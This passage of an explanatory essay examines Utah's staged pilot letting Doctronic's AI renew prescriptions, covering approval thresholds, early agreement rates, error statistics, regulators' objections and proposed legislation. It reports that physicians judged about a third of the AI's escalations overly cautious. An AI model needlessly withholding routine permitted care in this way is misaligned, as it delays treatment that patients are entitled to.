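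*Beyond autonomy*, a perspective in favour of AI "teammates", cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. This is a further reason to test a chain of agents as a whole.

Both sides also have something to gain. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual care company that Neal Khosla runs, and the AMA represents people whose work and income are at stake. These interests are a reason to want independent trials, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

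The two sides disagree mainly about diagnosis and prescribing, where the AMA wants a physician to have the final say and Emanuel would give it to whoever or whatever performs best. They disagree less about relationships than the headlines suggest. Breaking bad news is not one of the essay's five tasks, and Emanuel wants medical schools to put more emphasis on empathy. He also thinks hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

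Evidence could settle much of that conflict if both sides agreed to be bound by it, and the AMA has moved a little in this direction. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported in October that the AMA's new framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps by themselves) requires evidence before such systems are given clinical authority. That is hard to reconcile with the June policy, because a system that can be given authority is no longer only an assistive tool.

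## Extending autonomy in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

The most useful evidence on whether to give a system clinical authority comes from having it treat patients, which already requires some authority. Staged schemes address this problem by giving the system a little authority, checking the results, and giving it more only if the results are good. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, and has published its contract with the company involved and much of the argument that followed.

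### Certificates and licences

The reversibility criterion refers to certification schemes that grant autonomy in phases. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025), in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*, proposed certification for AI that can do many different medical tasks. Phased schemes resemble medical training, in which students pass exams, then treat patients while a senior doctor checks their decisions, and later work with less supervision. For software, the stages might look like this:

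| Stage | What it tests | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Past or simulated cases | Whether the program is right when it has all the information | A score that the regulator set in advance |
| Real patients, with approval before action | Whether it collects the right information and makes decisions that clinicians accept | A minimum rate of agreement and no dangerous errors |
| Real patients, with review of every decision afterwards | Whether patients come to harm when nobody steps in first | A low error rate over many more cases |
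| Real patients, with review of a sample | Whether good performance lasts | Nothing further, but bad results send the program back a stage |

A related proposal is to license clinical AI as states license clinicians. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician Eric Bressman argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians, so health care needs common standards for when they are ready to practise. Besides certifying performance, a licence can define a scope of practice, and the authority that issued it can investigate complaints and revoke it.

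Some groups have drafted model laws for US states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a recognised type of health care provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions developed through supervised practice. It would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The supermajority requirement is poorly suited to a staged scheme, because a regulator has to be able to return to an earlier stage quickly when results are poor.

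The comparison with clinicians has limits. An examiner can test a doctor on a sample of topics because someone who manages heart failure well can usually manage high blood pressure too. Software's abilities carry over less predictably from one task to another, and a company can quickly replace a program after it has been tested. A licence for software would therefore have to specify the task and the version.

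### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can arrange "regulatory mitigation", in which a state agency temporarily waives a rule for one company so the state can learn whether the rule still makes sense. Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, applied for regulatory mitigation to renew prescriptions.

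The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, and the renewal service opened in January 2026. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for letting AI authorise prescription renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

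Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law still applies and patients can still sue. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the division also promises not to discipline a clinician who relied on the AI and whose only role was to be the named prescriber. A harmed patient could still go to court, but a complaint to the division might not lead to discipline.

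The agreement covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Most of these drugs, such as statins, antidepressants and blood pressure tablets, treat long-term conditions, though the list also includes vitamins and a cough medicine. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

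### From request to pharmacy

A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The program searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It screens for interactions, allergies and reasons not to take the drug. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* explains that it uses a commercial drug database for this.
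5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The program has to escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a physician.

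Utah claims in its FAQ that its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate fewer requests. This is doubtful for Doctronic, because every escalation takes up a physician's time and one of the company's benchmarks is the share of requests that the AI approves.

### Moving from one phase to the next

Utah has since approved similar pilots, including one with Legion Health and one with Nolla Health. Legion also renews prescriptions, while Nolla's software diagnoses and treats mild acne. The Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's thresholds, and the FAQ gives those for pilots like Nolla's.

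| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the pharmacy receives the prescription | One physician, for the first 250 patients | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Condition for moving on | The agreement lists measures but no minimum levels | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stop", such as pregnancy |
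| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term review | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

Doctronic's agreement requires it to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with the AI, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement sets no minimum levels for these measures, so the company can't clearly pass or fail.

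The office later tightened the condition for leaving phase one. Under the original agreement, the 250 patients could have been spread over 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Now physicians must approve 250 prescriptions within each group of medications, and the office must consent, before that group can advance. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before all nine advance.

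Even a group can be too broad. The class of drugs that prevent blood clots includes both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger drug. If most of the 250 prescriptions in that class were for aspirin, the results would provide little evidence about apixaban.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and that the state has begun an independent review. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table shows what the percentages would mean if there were 250 requests.

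| Result | Percentage | If there were 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | about 164 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommendations | about 175 |
| AI escalated the case | 28% of requests | 70 |
| Physician found the escalation justified | 69% of escalations | about 48 |

The first physician agreed with the AI in 91% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed in 97%. In the 9% of cases where the first physician did not agree, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then looked at the case. The second physician usually thought the renewal was fine without that information.

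The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it apparently covered only the renewals the first physician had doubts about, not the ones that physician had approved. The 91% figure is therefore fairer to compare with the other pilots, assuming they define agreement the same way. It would miss both Legion's threshold of 98% and Nolla's of 95%, whereas 97% would meet Nolla's.

The 97% is still useful because, if a second doctor would usually have approved the renewal, many of the disagreements were probably the kind that doctors have with one another. To find out how many, the state would need pairs of physicians to judge the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation.

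Both figures also depend on what the AI asked, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient on apixaban about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer would see nothing wrong and agree. Automation bias could raise agreement further, and the reviewers' employer wants the pilot to succeed.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and its clinicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust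 evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

The physicians considered 31% of the escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the extra approvals would be borderline cases, which the 91% figure does not cover. After such a change, physicians should again approve those cases in advance until there is enough evidence about them.

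### How many errors a small trial can miss

As with the audits described earlier, a clean result rules out only the higher error rates. For 250 renewals with no serious error, the limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^250 = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 1.2%

rule of three:   highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases
                 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%
```

The true rate may be far lower, but a trial of this size can't show that.

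| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one, as first agreed) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

This assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they caught only 60%, as in the earlier example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2% (3 ÷ 150) even if they found none in 250 cases. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones. People who try a new AI service early may be healthier, or more comfortable typing answers, than those who come later.

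The monthly samples in phase three would not fill the gap. If the service handled 10,000 renewals a month and 0.1% had a serious error, a 5% sample would contain one of the 10 monthly errors every two months on average. Sampling can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but the state would have to hear about rare errors from pharmacists, hospitals and patients.

Physicians who clear renewal requests between appointments also make serious errors, and Utah has no rate for those errors either. Until it does, the state can't tell whether a rate of 0.24% would be better or worse than usual care.

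### The three criteria and a renewal

Explicit rules can cover much of a renewal. A program can check whether the name on the bottle matches the patient, whether the drug is on the list, whether two drugs interact, and how long ago the patient saw a clinician. Rules for judging whether the drug still works or is causing a new symptom are harder to write. For example, lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, can cause a dry cough, but so can a cold. The program can avoid judging the cause by escalating every patient with a new cough, which makes its part of the decision easier to encode but gives physicians more work.

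The inputs are a bigger problem than the rules. Surescripts shows what doctors prescribed and pharmacies dispensed, but not the patient's blood pressure or kidney function. Patients can report side effects they feel, but not a kidney problem they don't know about.

Reversibility varies greatly across the list of drugs:

| Wrong renewal | Possible harm | When someone would notice | Can anyone undo it? |
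|---|---|---|---|
| Cetirizine for hay fever that has gone | Drowsiness and a small expense | Perhaps never | Yes |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, when blood sodium has fallen | Confusion or a fall | At the next blood test, or when the patient becomes ill | Usually, if a test comes in time |
| Sertraline, an antidepressant, after a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder | Mania | Within days or weeks, often by relatives | The episode is treatable, but its consequences may last |
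| Apixaban in a patient with a bleeding ulcer | Severe blood loss | When symptoms appear | Not always |
| Lisinopril during pregnancy | Damage to the baby's kidneys | When a clinician reviews her medicines | Not always |

Utah applies a form of this criterion. According to the FAQ, the greater the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to test a use of AI. The FAQ keeps stakes and reversibility separate, unlike Safavi-Naini and colleagues' wording.

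Shorter prescriptions limit how long an error lasts only if the next check is different from the last one. A patient with a 30-day supply returns after a month to the same program, which may ask the same questions and make the same mistake. A blood test or a visit to a clinician is more likely to catch the error.

Refusing a renewal can also do harm. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines. He blames difficulty getting a prescription for about 30% of the problem. That difficulty includes cost, which a renewal does not remove, so the service could prevent only part of that share.

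Renewing a prescription doesn't seem to require a human relationship, but patients may lose something if the visit disappears. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. A woman who comes about her blood pressure tablets may leave with an appointment for a mammogram. Without the visit, she would mostly lose information and the opportunity for other care, and a reminder or compulsory check-up could replace some of that. The relational criterion would apply to a patient who uses the visit to mention something she would not have made an appointment for, such as a violent husband. The requirement to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals preserves some of these conversations.

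### The licensing board's objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every renewal requires reassessment and clinical judgement, to adjust doses, look for side effects and make sure the drug still works. Without this, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

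The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies replied that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This answered the board's worry about the patients Doctronic was treating in April, but the agencies did not explain why the later phases would be safe, and the board's argument is strongest about those phases.

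The board's standard is also higher than usual practice. Many doctors would also fail a requirement to fully reassess the patient at every renewal, because clinics often approve requests in batches with little review. But the board is right that the risk of outdated treatment builds up over repeated renewals. Reviewers who check one renewal at a time could find each one reasonable without ever considering whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

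Other organisations took up the board's concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

### The memorandum on health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew drugs without seeing the patient's health record. The office considered three options in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May:

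- Option A: require Doctronic to obtain the record, or have the patient speak to one of its clinicians in a free video visit.
- Option B: recommend one of these to every patient, but let patients decline and record their reasons.
- Option C: change nothing.

The office chose B, arguing that many other prescribers lack a full record. Telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

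The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. An emergency doctor without a record can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know the customer. Records also matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats.

The office's main argument for B over A is less convincing. It states that the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a record would add little. But in the same document it proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. For these drugs, the office is proposing something close to option A. Setting the requirement drug by drug makes more sense than applying one rule to a list that ranges from apixaban to vitamin E.

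The memorandum also proposed regular visits to a physician, limits on steroids, and questions about bleeding before each renewal of the three blood-thinning drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with products containing butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The FAQ doesn't mention whether Doctronic has adopted the other safeguards.

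### Mello's assessment

Mello, a professor at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis" rather than outright dismissal. Many patients can't easily see a doctor, renewal requests add unpaid work for clinicians, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. But she also found that the pilot had little evidence behind it before the launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing urgent complaints is a different task from renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets.

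In March, Mello wrote that she saw no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own. The state had promised to share findings publicly when it announced the partnership in January (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). It has now published some findings and begun an independent review.

Mello was also concerned about who would pay for errors. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

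TechTarget reports that she also worries about "scope creep", where a system's maker may change it substantially after a health service has accepted it, with less scrutiny than at the start. Utah's agreement limits the tasks and the drugs, but the proposal attached to it promises "continuous improvement" of the AI. If the program changes halfway through the 250 cases, the results won't properly describe either version.

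### The pilot at the end of 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, with physicians approving every renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and extending it required the office to decide again. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running on 1 December, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

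Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that the wider programme had grown to include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The acne software can start treatment, though only with creams and similar low-risk products. Utah approved it before Doctronic had publicly shown that its AI could safely continue treatment alone.

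On 24 November, the office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Reviews don't count if they cover only a sample of outputs, happen afterwards, or are done by someone with too little time or information. By this definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot could include meaningful review.

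The draft would still allow the later phases, but only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability. Nonalgorithmic notes that the wording might also cover a hospital that configures such a system, which could make hospitals reluctant to let software act before review even where the evidence supports doing so.
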